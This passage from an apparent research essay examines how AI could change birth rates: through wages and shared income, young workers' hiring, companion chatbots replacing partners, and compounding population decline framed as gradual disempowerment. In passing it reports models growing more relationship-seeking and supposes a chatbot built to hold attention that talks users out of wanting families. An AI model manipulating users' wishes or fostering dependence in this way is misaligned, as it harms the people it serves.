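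Part of the lottery effect might disappear if everybody received the money, because a poor man would no longer gain relative to other men who might be looking for a partner. Among unmarried Swedish men, winning a million kronor raised the chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or about 30 per cent, and the effect seems to have been concentrated among men with below-average incomes. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that extra time spent married accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of men's additional children.

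Wealth has affected births more in poorer societies. Cesarini and colleagues cite a study of an 1832 lottery in the American state of Georgia, where winners received land worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. Winners had 0.18 more children than losers, and the difference lasted for the 18 years the study covered. But frontier land also gave a family's children work to do, which dividends from an AI company would not.

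### Alaska's dividend

Alaska comes closer to a basic income. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. In 2024 it was $1,702 each. An early study found that the dividend raised fertility by about 13 per cent in the first years.

*A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation* (Luo and Zhou, 2026) shows that much of this effect was a change in when women had children. Luo and Zhou compared Alaskan women with women in the rest of the country from 1976 to 2025, separately for each birth cohort at each age. The dividend raised births among women in their early twenties relative to its average effect and lowered them among women in their mid-thirties. Completed fertility still rose by about 0.1 children per woman in the cohorts that received the dividend early on, with the largest rise among women born in the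 late 1960s. For women starting families today, Luo and Zhou project an effect close to zero.

An increase of 0.1 is surprisingly large compared with the lottery results, probably partly because children receive the dividend too. At the 2024 rate, a child would bring a family about $30,000 over eighteen years. In the formula, the dividend both raises $d$ and lowers $g$, so the Alaskan result doesn't show what a payment to adults alone would do.

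The estimate is also uncertain because there are only six years of data from before the dividend, and for part of that time an oil pipeline's construction was drawing workers into the state. Luo and Zhou say the fading effect could reflect a real change in how people respond, a change in who lives in Alaska, or noise from women who have not finished having children. At best, the Alaskan evidence suggests that a modest income for everyone, including children, can add about 5 per cent to completed fertility, and that the gain may not last.

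### Young workers' jobs since ChatGPT

So far AI has changed who gets hired more than how many people have jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. Total employment in these firms had grown by about 6 per cent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

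Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others ($0.89/1.10\approx0.81$). Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more. Base pay did not adjust in the same way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it to help them do tasks themselves.

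Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early signs, not proof that AI was the cause. Exposed occupations had already been diverging from others before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces the gap to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

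Adjusting for education may remove some of AI's effect, though, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that new graduates bring to a job. The shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI probably caused part of the shortfall, but nobody can yet say how much.

Evidence from the Nordic countries is mixed. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues compared jobs within the same Swedish firms. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3 per cent. The average effect since ChatGPT's release was more than twice as large for young women as for young men. But employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was already following slightly different trends before the release.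 They also note that a similar study of Finnish firms found no displacement.

Neither the American nor the Swedish study measured births. Direct evidence on AI and fertility is bound to be limited, because the people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are still in their twenties, and their completed fertility will not be known until the 2040s. Researchers can ask people sooner whether fear of AI is putting them off having children, but a yes may mean waiting a year or never having a child. For now, the best approach is to combine evidence on how AI has affected jobs with older evidence on how jobs affect births.

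The closest precedents are probably the professional women in Finland and Austria who had fewer children after losing a job, since AI mostly affects office work and women's jobs are more exposed to it on average. About 57 per cent of young American workers were in the exposed occupations, so a 19 per cent shortfall in those occupations equals about 11 per cent of the age group's jobs. At the Finnish rate, job losses on that scale would lower completed fertility by only about 0.003 children per woman. An effect ten times as large would lower a total fertility rate of 1.6 by about 2 per cent.

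That sum probably overstates the number of people without work, because total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent. Many who might once have become programmers found other work. But, as in the American factory towns, worry among people who still have jobs could lower births by more than the missing jobs do.

### Dearer land and cheaper help at home

AI could also make children more expensive. In the more extreme future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Families would then pay more for housing, heating, transport and food, so $g$ would rise. If it rose from 5 to 6, the couple earning 100 would have 1.88 children instead of 2.0, a fall of 6 per cent. The couple earning 50 would have 1.36 instead of 1.5, a fall of 9 per cent. Money costs make up a larger share of the total cost of a child when wages are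 low, so these higher prices would reduce births most among people whose wages AI had already lowered.

As with AI's profits, the effect of higher land prices on births would depend on who owns the land. By the estimates for American housing, a 10 per cent rise in rents would lower births among renters by 1 to 5 per cent, while owners would become richer and may have more children. If AI companies or a few investors owned most of the land, fewer families would gain from higher prices, so births among owners would offset less of the fall among renters.

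Machines that cook, clean and watch over children would work in the other direction, by lowering $k$. If they halved the time each child takes, the couple earning 50 would be back at 2.0 children, and the couple earning 100 would have 3.0. But if the machines cost $2,500 a year per child, the poorer couple would gain nothing, because the time saved is worth exactly that much to them. People with no prospect of paid work would gain no income from the saved time, though they might still value the extra rest.

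Parents may not want to hand over childcare, the most time-consuming part of raising a child. The American lottery winners who had children sooner were much less likely than other new parents to work or study in the following years. They seem to have used the money to stay at home with a baby rather than pay someone else to look after it. A machine that did the laundry might therefore raise births more than one that looked after the child. Wabenga Yango concludes that reducing the time children take would support fertility better than slowing automation. That follows from a model in which raising a child takes only time, but families who can't afford a second bedroom need more money or cheaper housing.

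AI could lead parents to spend less or more on each child's education. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills that AI will soon have. If parents decided that tutoring and a good university no longer led to a good job, they might spend less on each child and have more children. This could matter in South Korea, where the cost of education does much to limit family size. But if a few well-paid careers remained, parents might compete even harder for them, and AI's effect on hiring so far has given young people more reason to compete.

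### Three scenarios for the TFR

The ranges below are judgements, not statistical estimates. They apply to a rich country with a TFR of 1.6, about ten years after the change in wages, and compare births with what they would have been without AI. They leave out the effects of chatbots as partners and of any separate change in norms. Some of the change in each case could come from people having children earlier or later, so completed fertility would probably change by less.

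| Scenario | Numbers in the formula | Change in births by the formula | Reasoned range for the TFR | A TFR of 1.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mostly helps workers | Wage rises from 100 to 120 | +6% | −3% to +3% | 1.55 to 1.65 |
| AI replaces workers, and everyone shares the income | Wage falls to 50, other income of 50 | +50% | −10% to +10% | 1.44 to 1.76 |
| AI replaces workers, and most families get little of the income | Wage falls to 50, money cost of a child rises to 6 | −32% | −30% to −5% | 1.12 to 1.52 |

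If AI mostly helps workers, its effects on births are small and partly cancel out. Fewer entry-level jobs might lower births by up to 2 per cent. More flexible work might raise them by about as much, judging by the estimate for remote work. Higher wages add little, because they also increase the income parents give up when they take time to care for children.

When AI replaces workers and everyone shares the income, the formula gives a baby boom, which is hard to believe. Lottery winners responded to extra money at most a fifth as strongly as the formula implies, and in this scenario families have no extra money, only more time. Births might still rise, because that time is worth something to parents, and Alaska's early cohorts had about 5 per cent more children with a much smaller payment. But men without jobs have been less likely to find partners, and an equal payment to everyone would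 not give any of them an advantage over other men. Couples would also have to trust the government to keep paying them for eighteen years or more, even though it no longer needed their work or taxes.

The largest fall in births comes when most families lose wages and receive little in return. The Swedish lottery estimate implies that halving a family's income would lower births by about 10 per cent, while the American one implies almost no change. Neither includes the effect of insecurity. Evidence from American factory towns suggests a much larger effect. The loss of about 12 jobs for every 1,000 young adults there went with a fall in births of a little under 2 per cent. If the effect scales proportionally, losing one job in ten would mean about 15 per cent fewer births, and losing one in five about 30 per cent. The actual fall could be smaller, because men lost most of those factory-town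 jobs and that seems to do more damage to marriage, or larger, because people in those towns could still move to places with work.

A country could move from one scenario to another. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible scenario, inspired by earlier economic simulations, in which wages grow while some tasks still require people, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. In that case, births might hold steady or rise a little for years before falling.

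## Could AI companions reduce partnering and births?

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or romantic partners. They could lower births without changing anyone's income if people spend time with them instead of finding or keeping a partner. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI partners but don't connect them with births.

### Couples and births per couple

If nearly all births are to couples, the TFR is roughly the share of women in couples, $p$, times the births per woman in a couple, $b$:

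$$\text{TFR}\approx p\times b$$

A substitute for partners would mainly lower $p$. The share of a past fall in fertility that came from fewer couples is then

$$\frac{\ln(p_1/p_0)}{\ln(\text{TFR}_1/\text{TFR}_0)},$$

where 0 marks the start of the period and 1 the end. The table applies this to official TFRs and to the UN estimates of women aged 25 to 39 living with a partner that Baudin and colleagues report.

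| Country | In a couple, 2010 to 2020 | TFR, 2010 to 2020 | Share of the fall from fewer couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 72% to 70% | 1.87 to 1.37 | about 10% |
| United States | 68% to 66% | 1.93 to 1.64 | about 20% |
| Sweden | 71% to 67% | 1.98 to 1.67 | about 35% |
| South Korea | 69% to 57% | 1.23 to 0.84 | about 50% |
| Spain | 69% to 61% | 1.37 to 1.19 | about 85% |

These figures are rough because they ignore births to single women and to anyone under 25. They also treat every missing couple as a cause of missing births, although some people stay single because they don't want children. Finland has better data. *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?* (Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä, 2022) also found that the fall in first births there since 2010 came more from lower birth rates within couples than from changes in partnering.

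Marriage appears to matter much more in Egypt, where few people have children outside it. *Marriage, contraception, and fertility decline in Egypt* attributes 64 per cent of the fall in fertility between 2014 and 2021 to marriage and 32 per cent to contraception. But its model implies that fertility fell by 44 per cent, while Egypt's national surveys show a fall of less than 20 per cent, so these shares are doubtful.

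The share was small in the past, but a new technology could make it larger. If chatbots began to replace partners in Finland, births there would fall for a second reason.

### Who uses AI companions?

Surveys of AI companionship give very different figures, mainly because they ask about different things. The broadest is a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Most didn't rate the companionship very highly, and 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. The published results do not separate men from women.

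Adults report similar levels of occasional use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33 per cent of 2,028 British adults surveyed had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. The odds of such use fell by about 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 20-year-old's odds were a little over twice a 60-year-old's. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27 per cent of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

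Romantic use matters more for births. About a third of American men aged 18 to 30 say they have tried an AI romantic companion, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025). Just over a third of those users spend more than an hour a week with one. In a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, reported in Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, men were only slightly more likely than women to use these companions.

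The same survey found that 15 per cent of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey with the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, says people in relationships may be at least as likely as single people to do this. If so, many users already have a partner, and the risk for them is that the chatbot weakens that relationship.

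### Do lonely people choose chatbots, or do chatbots isolate people?

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Chatbots could isolate people, or isolated people could turn to chatbots, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, surveying them four times in a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use then felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. The evidence that lonely people choose chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate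 feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) also reports that people did not use chatbots more after a breakup.

Heavier users may differ. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person. However, the study measured both at the second survey, so it can't show which came first, and almost two-thirds of the users had dropped out by then. Fewer than 4 per cent of those who kept using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

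In a randomised trial, Kirk and colleagues had British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that it behaved more warmly and sought a relationship with some people, and was colder with others. The warmer versions made people sadder to end conversations and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. This result rules out more than a tiny harm from warmth, but because both groups talked to an AI, the trial could not detect harms common to warm and cold chatbots.

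*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. At the end, the groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the third. That wish could lead people to meet others, or it could mean that the chatbot left them unsatisfied. Only 155 people finished the study, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

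A chatbot can also make people feel better for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which texting a chatbot daily helped less than texting a randomly chosen human peer.

The clearest evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who mostly use it for purposes other than companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, 84 per cent of whom used it mainly for productivity. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the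 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and was still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment ended. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have asked ChatGPT for.

This study has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, while the others could earn less than $6, and more of the others dropped out (26 per cent, against 14). If the effect is real, it could reach many more people than romantic chatbots do. People sometimes meet partners through small favours and conversations that an assistant makes unnecessary, so assistants could reduce these meetings, much as phones may have reduced the time teenagers spent together.

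### From loneliness to dating

Less contact with friends may not mean fewer couples. None of these studies followed single people to see whether they found a partner or had a child.

The closest evidence is about what people intend. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a survey of 503 Chinese adults who had romantic relationships with virtual characters, many of them in dating games. Participants who felt emotionally fulfilled by the character were less interested in marrying a real person, especially if they were men, but those who felt happy and competent in the relationship had more favourable attitudes to marriage. The survey questioned people only once and recruited some of them through other participants. It also included no one without a virtual partner, so it can't show whether having one lowers the chance of marriage.

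### How AI could help people find partners and raise children

The favourable attitudes in the Chinese survey suggest that AI could help shy people, who might practise conversation with a chatbot and become more confident on dates. But Kirk and colleagues found that a month of practice did not improve people's social health. They did not train anyone in dating, though, and a chatbot designed to send people out to meet others might do better than one designed to keep them talking.

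AI could also help people find partners they would otherwise never have met, by improving how online platforms match them. Adserà notes that these platforms have been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013, and that their algorithms already determine who sees whom. Yet the share of young American women in couples has fallen slightly since 2010, while the platforms spread. Adserà also expects the algorithms to match people with similar education more often, which would do little to help men without degrees who already struggle to find partners.

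Couples might have more children if machines did more of the work at home. Adserà cites a survey of 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain, who expected that within a decade machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on domestic tasks. They expected 44 per cent for housework but only 28 per cent for care. More births per couple could partly make up for there being fewer couples, but this would not help people who remained single.

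### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's 2026 rules on emotional dependence began as a draft that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published for comment in December 2025. The draft covered AI services that imitate human personality and emotional exchange. Under the draft, providers could not design these services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent, and they had to remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use.

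Some press reports link the rules to China's low birth rate. Raising births was not among the draft's stated purposes, which were the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. A demographic motive is therefore an inference, though a plausible one given China's low fertility. The two-hour reminder would probably have little effect on births. If Chinese users resemble young American men, most spend less than an hour a week with a romantic companion and would never see it.

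### If 5 per cent never form a couple

Suppose a country has a TFR of 1.6. Of its women, 80 per cent form a lasting couple and have 1.9 children each on average, while the other 20 per cent have 0.4. If AI companions mean that 5 per cent of the women who would have formed couples never do, the share in couples falls from 80 to 76 per cent:

$$0.76\times1.9+0.24\times0.4=1.54$$

The TFR falls by 0.06. If single women had no children, it would fall by the full 5 per cent, or 0.08, to 1.52. Completed fertility would fall too, because these women never form a couple. The loss would be smaller if they found a partner later instead.

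The calculation assumes that the missing couples would have had an average number of children. People who settle for a chatbot may have wanted fewer, which would reduce the loss. The calculation also assumes that other people's families stay the same size. With social feedback as strong as Galiani and Sosa's central estimate, a loss of 0.06 would grow to about 0.07.

The result depends most on who gives up looking for a partner. If 5 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women withdrew, and the people they would have settled down with found nobody else, almost 10 per cent of couples would never form ($1-0.95^2=0.0975$). The TFR would fall by about 0.12, to 1.48. If only men withdrew and the women they would have settled down with found other partners, as seems to happen with some low-earning men in Norway, births might hardly change.

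If 15 per cent of young adults regularly used romantic chatbots, a third of those users would have to stay single for life because of them to reach the 5 per cent figure. The trials so far don't suggest an effect that large. If the true figure were 1 per cent, the TFR would fall by only about 0.01. But the trials lasted a month at most and tested adults, not people who had grown up with a companion since the age of 13. The technology is also changing. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour towards users had increased steadily.

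A 5 per cent fall in the number of couples would still be smaller than some recent declines that predate ChatGPT. In Spain, the share of women aged 25 to 39 living with a partner fell by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2020.

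## How fast would population shrink, and would that be disempowerment?

Losing 0.06 or 0.16 children per woman sounds minor, but a lasting loss compounds, because each smaller generation goes on to have fewer children. If death rates are steady and nobody migrates, each generation is TFR/2.1 times the size of the one before. With 30 years to a generation, a population that starts at $N_0$ has

$$N(t)=N_0\left(\frac{\text{TFR}}{2.1}\right)^{t/30}$$

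people after $t$ years. Its yearly rate of change is

$$r=\frac{\ln(\text{TFR}/2.1)}{30},$$

and when the TFR is below 2.1 the population halves every $\ln 2/|r|$ years.

| TFR | Example | Yearly change | Years to halve | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | A little below replacement | −0.5% | 135 | 60% |
| 1.6 | A rich country without any effect of AI | −0.9% | 76 | 40% |
| 1.54 | The same country if 5% of couples never form | −1.0% | 67 | 36% |
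| 1.44 | The same country with 10% fewer births | −1.3% | 55 | 28% |
| 1.12 | The lowest figure in the scenarios for AI and work | −2.1% | 33 | 12% |
| 1.0 | Roughly East Asia today | −2.5% | 28 | 8% |

The formula applies once population momentum has run out. It assumes a lasting TFR, not one temporarily lowered by postponed births. Later motherhood slows the decline a little by lengthening generations. If a generation took 32 years, a population with a TFR of 1.6 would halve every 82 years.

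### How much of the decline would be due to AI?

At a TFR of 1.6, a country of 100 million people would shrink to 40 million after a century. If AI lowered births by 10 per cent, the country would shrink to 28 million, and its population would halve about 21 years sooner. AI would account for 12 million of the 72 million decline, because the population would have fallen by 60 million anyway.

By contrast, in the worst scenario, with a TFR of 1.12, AI would cause more than half of the yearly decline, and the country would lose seven-eighths of its population in a century.

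A given percentage cut in births adds the same amount to the yearly rate of population decline wherever fertility starts. Ten per cent fewer births adds about 0.35 percentage points, which would halve a population otherwise exactly at replacement in about 200 years. AI could therefore start a decline only where fertility would otherwise have stayed at replacement or higher. Two-thirds of the world's people already live in countries where fertility is below replacement, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*.

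Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, applied the same logic to the whole world. They followed the UN's central projection to 2100, then assumed that fertility in every country would converge on the same low level. If that level were 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, yearly births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million in 2445. If it were 1.5, about a tenth lower, births would fall below 10 million in 2345. The 10 million threshold is an arbitrary marker for a world that might struggle to sustain a complex economy. On these assumptions, a lasting 10 per cent cut in fertility would make births fall below it a century sooner, but they would eventually do so even without the cut.

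### Has low fertility ever recovered?

These projections depend on fertility staying low for centuries. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), from Sex, Drugs and Economics, reports Geruso and Spears's main evidence for this. Completed cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, and no later cohort in any of them has reached 2.1. Japan's total fertility rate has been below replacement for about fifty years. The decline also doesn't pause at replacement, because each couple chooses only the size of its own family.

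The United States is a partial exception. Its completed fertility fell to about 2.0 for women born in the 1950s, then rose to about 2.2 for those born in the early 1970s (Economist Writing Every Day, *The US Has One of the Highest Fertility Rates Among Peer Countries*, 2026). That rise is larger than most estimates of what governments have achieved with money. But American completed fertility had never dropped below 1.9, so the country is not one of the 24. Kearney and Levine also found that later cohorts have fallen behind again.

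The 24 cases are also weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be, because the countries resemble one another and share many of the same influences. Researchers can count only women who have finished having children, so the record covers at most about thirty birth years since these countries first crossed the threshold. Thirty cohorts without a recovery are a good reason to expect low fertility for the rest of this century, but weak evidence about fertility in 2345. Geruso and Spears don't claim certainty, and they cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

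A recovery would need larger families as well as more mothers. In countries with good records, women born in 1976 had fewer children on average than women born in 1956. Rising childlessness accounted for 37 per cent of that fall, and mothers having fewer children accounted for the rest. Helping more people find a partner could therefore reverse little more than a third of the decline, even if it undid the whole rise in childlessness.

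*Long-term population projections* (2024), by Spears, Vyas and colleagues, finds that if fertility recovers, the size at which world population could eventually settle depends on when the rise back towards replacement begins. By the formula above, that size halves with every 76 years of delay at a TFR of 1.6, or every 55 years at 1.44.

### Could high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

Some researchers expect fertility to recover because people from large families tend to have large families themselves. If a few groups keep having many children, and those children do the same, the groups' share of the population grows until average fertility is above replacement again. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades.

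Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that this conclusion does not follow automatically. In their model, women in the high-fertility group have $F$ daughters each, where 1 is replacement, and a share $p$ of those daughters go on to have large families too. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only when

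$$pF>1.$$

Suppose women in the high-fertility group average $F = 1.2$ daughters each. The group shrinks unless more than 83 per cent of those daughters follow their mothers. Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which people switch in both directions. Eighty per cent of the high-fertility group's daughters stay in it, and a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women, who average 0.33 daughters each, join it. The whole population still shrinks, but only by about 1.3 per cent a generation.

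A group with seven children per woman would pass this test easily. Its $F$ is about 3.3, so it would grow even if two-thirds of its daughters left. Keeping its fertility high therefore matters more than keeping all its children, but most groups' fertility has fallen. Arenberg and colleagues found fertility falling in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, and in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility in both groups dropped by about 20 per cent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

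So far, inheritance has had a small effect on average fertility. Geruso and Spears cite a study by Vogl, which found that in populations with a TFR below three, differences in family size between groups raise the TFR by about 4 per cent on average. In a country with a TFR of 1.6, that is about 0.06, roughly what the country would lose if 5 per cent of its couples never formed.

But a small effect could grow. Suppose 1 per cent of a country had four children per woman and 80 per cent of those children stayed in the group, while everyone else had 1.6 children per woman. By the model above, if nobody joined the group, total population would fall for about 150 years, to a little under 40 per cent of its starting size, and then rise. For this to happen, the group would have to resist for five generations the pressures that have lowered fertility nearly everywhere else. In a simulation by Warren,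 also cited by Geruso and Spears, a major effect on world population took around seven centuries. High-fertility groups are a good reason to doubt that humanity would shrink to nothing, but they are unlikely to prevent a long decline first.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also say that changes in the make-up of the population could make their forecast wrong. Even so, they expect fertility to hold at about 1.8 in very religious societies, still below replacement, and to settle around 1.2 in Latin America.

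### The argument from fewer births to disempowerment

A fall in births caused by AI could count as a form of gradual disempowerment if four things were true:

1. AI lowers births.
2. The fall persists.
3. Fewer people means less human influence over the economy, culture and the state.
4. Nobody chose this outcome.

AI could raise or lower births through its effect on work, depending mainly on who receives the income. It could also lower births if it improved medicine and lengthened lives. In Wabenga Yango's model, longer lives lower fertility because people save more for a longer retirement and spend less of their time and money on children. But longer lives would also keep more people alive at any one time, so population would fall by less than births did.

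Low fertility has persisted wherever it has taken hold, but an extra fall caused by AI might be temporary. Losing a generation's worth of office jobs might lower births for a decade, with the effect fading as young people trained for other work. But no economic force pulls fertility back to 2.1, so if AI changed what people expect from adult life, births could stay lower after the disruption ended. The halving times for 1.44 and 1.12 assume a permanent change of this kind. If the TFR fell from 1.6 to 1.44 for only 30 years, the population would end up 10 per cent smaller than otherwise and then resume its earlier pace of decline.

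### Fewer people, or less influence for each?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a smaller population would have less influence. In 1950 the world had about 2.5 billion people, less than a third of today's number, and they ran its economies and governments without sharing control with machines.

Population size has little effect on people's share of production, as a simple example shows. Suppose people produce 90 per cent of an economy's output and AI produces 10 per cent. If the population halves and AI's output stays the same, people still produce 82 per cent. If the population holds steady and AI's output grows ninetyfold, people produce 9 per cent. At a TFR of 1.6, the population takes 76 years to halve. Wabenga Yango cites an estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, a pace that would give a ninetyfold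 rise in just over five years. Output may not grow as fast as spending, and spending can't keep growing that fast for long. Still, if people's share of production collapses this century, the growth of AI will have contributed far more than the fall in births.

People's share of output is also only a rough guide to their influence. They can own AI systems, vote on how governments use them, and refuse to buy what they make. These powers depend much more on laws and ownership than on population size.

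A smaller population can even give each person more influence, because scarce workers can ask for more. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) examined seven decades of data on birth rates and later incomes. According to NBER's summary of the study, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), countries with one fewer birth a year per 100 people in 1950 had about 26 per cent higher output per worker in 2020. American areas with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 had about 16 per cent more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. Total output was no lower in either case.

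These are associations, and places with low birth rates differ in other ways, though the results remained after adjustments for education, urbanisation and regional trends. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared countries' losses in the Second World War and found that having fewer young people mattered, while having fewer people overall did not. Their explanation is that firms invent and buy labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce. In the past, the remaining workers became more productive and earned more. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative cautions that the response may differ in the age of AI. Scarce workers gain bargaining power when machines make them more productive, but they lose it if machines do the whole job.

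Population affects the balance of power between countries. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) projects that if AI transformed production, the United States would produce 25.3 per cent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 per cent. It also finds that rapid progress in AI reinforces the demographic forces that favour the United States. A country whose population shrinks faster than its rivals' may well lose influence, but to other people rather than to AI.

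Another danger, which worries Geruso and Spears, is that a world of a few hundred million people, or a few million, might not survive a disaster that a larger population could withstand. That is a serious concern, but it is about the twenty-fourth century, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen while billions of people are still alive.

### Did anyone choose it?

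No government or electorate decided that world fertility should fall below replacement. Geruso and Spears suggest that depopulation may be an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. If a larger population makes everyone somewhat richer or safer, neither a couple deciding on a second child nor a single country has a reason to count that benefit.

But a change isn't disempowerment just because nobody collectively decided on it. World population roughly quadrupled in the twentieth century without a collective decision either. It matters more whether individuals got the families they wanted. A couple who want one child and have one are exercising control over their lives, even if millions of similar choices shrink the population. A couple who want two children but have none because they can't find secure work lack that control.

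The fertility gap is the best available measure of the difference. Economics Observatory reports that people across high-income countries have fewer children than their stated ideal because of money, poor health and trouble finding a suitable partner. In the international surveys that Fernández and colleagues used, the average ideal was 2.31 children in 2022. The table compares that average with the completed fertility figures in *With a Whimper*, assuming that ideals in each place are close to it.

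| Place | Completed cohort fertility | Gap from an ideal of 2.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Scotland | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Taiwan | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 1.4 | 0.9 |

If everyone had the number of children they call ideal, population would grow by about 0.3 per cent a year instead of shrinking, so by this measure people did not choose the existing decline.

That reading is too strong, because an ideal leaves out what people would have to give up to reach it. Someone who thinks three children ideal may still weigh the options and choose one child and a career. Surveys also often ask about the ideal family in general, which can differ from what respondents want for themselves. The unmet wish for children is probably smaller than these gaps, but it is unlikely to be zero, since people name infertility and the lack of a partner among their reasons for having fewer.

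AI's contribution would be the change in the gap between the number of children people want and the number they have. Suppose births fall from 1.6 to 1.44 per woman. If the ideal stays at 2.31, the gap widens from 0.71 to 0.87, and people have less of what they want. If the ideal also falls by 0.16, the gap doesn't change, which suggests that people want smaller families. But that could still be harmful. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could come to shape culture in ways that don't serve people. If a chatbot built to hold attention persuaded users that they didn't want a family, the gap would stay the same even though the product had changed their wishes. Parents, churches and television also change people's wishes, so it is hard to say when such influence stops being ordinary culture and becomes a loss of control.

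### When people lose influence first

Births could also fall because people had already lost influence. In absolute disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people struggle to pay for food, land and energy. They would have fewer children as a result, much as births fell in American factory towns after men lost their jobs.

People's loss of influence could start to lower births well before anyone went hungry. Governments pay for nurseries and parental leave partly because they will need the children's work and taxes. If they came to rely on AI for both, a finance ministry could cut that budget without losing much. Births might then fall a little further. Raising the birth rate would not restore people's influence, because the extra children would have no more bargaining power than their parents.

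However, for most of history, people with very little say over their own lives had large families, and the long decline in births came partly as women gained more say over theirs. Since falling births have often been a sign that people were gaining power, they can't by themselves show that people are losing it.

### Ageing and automation

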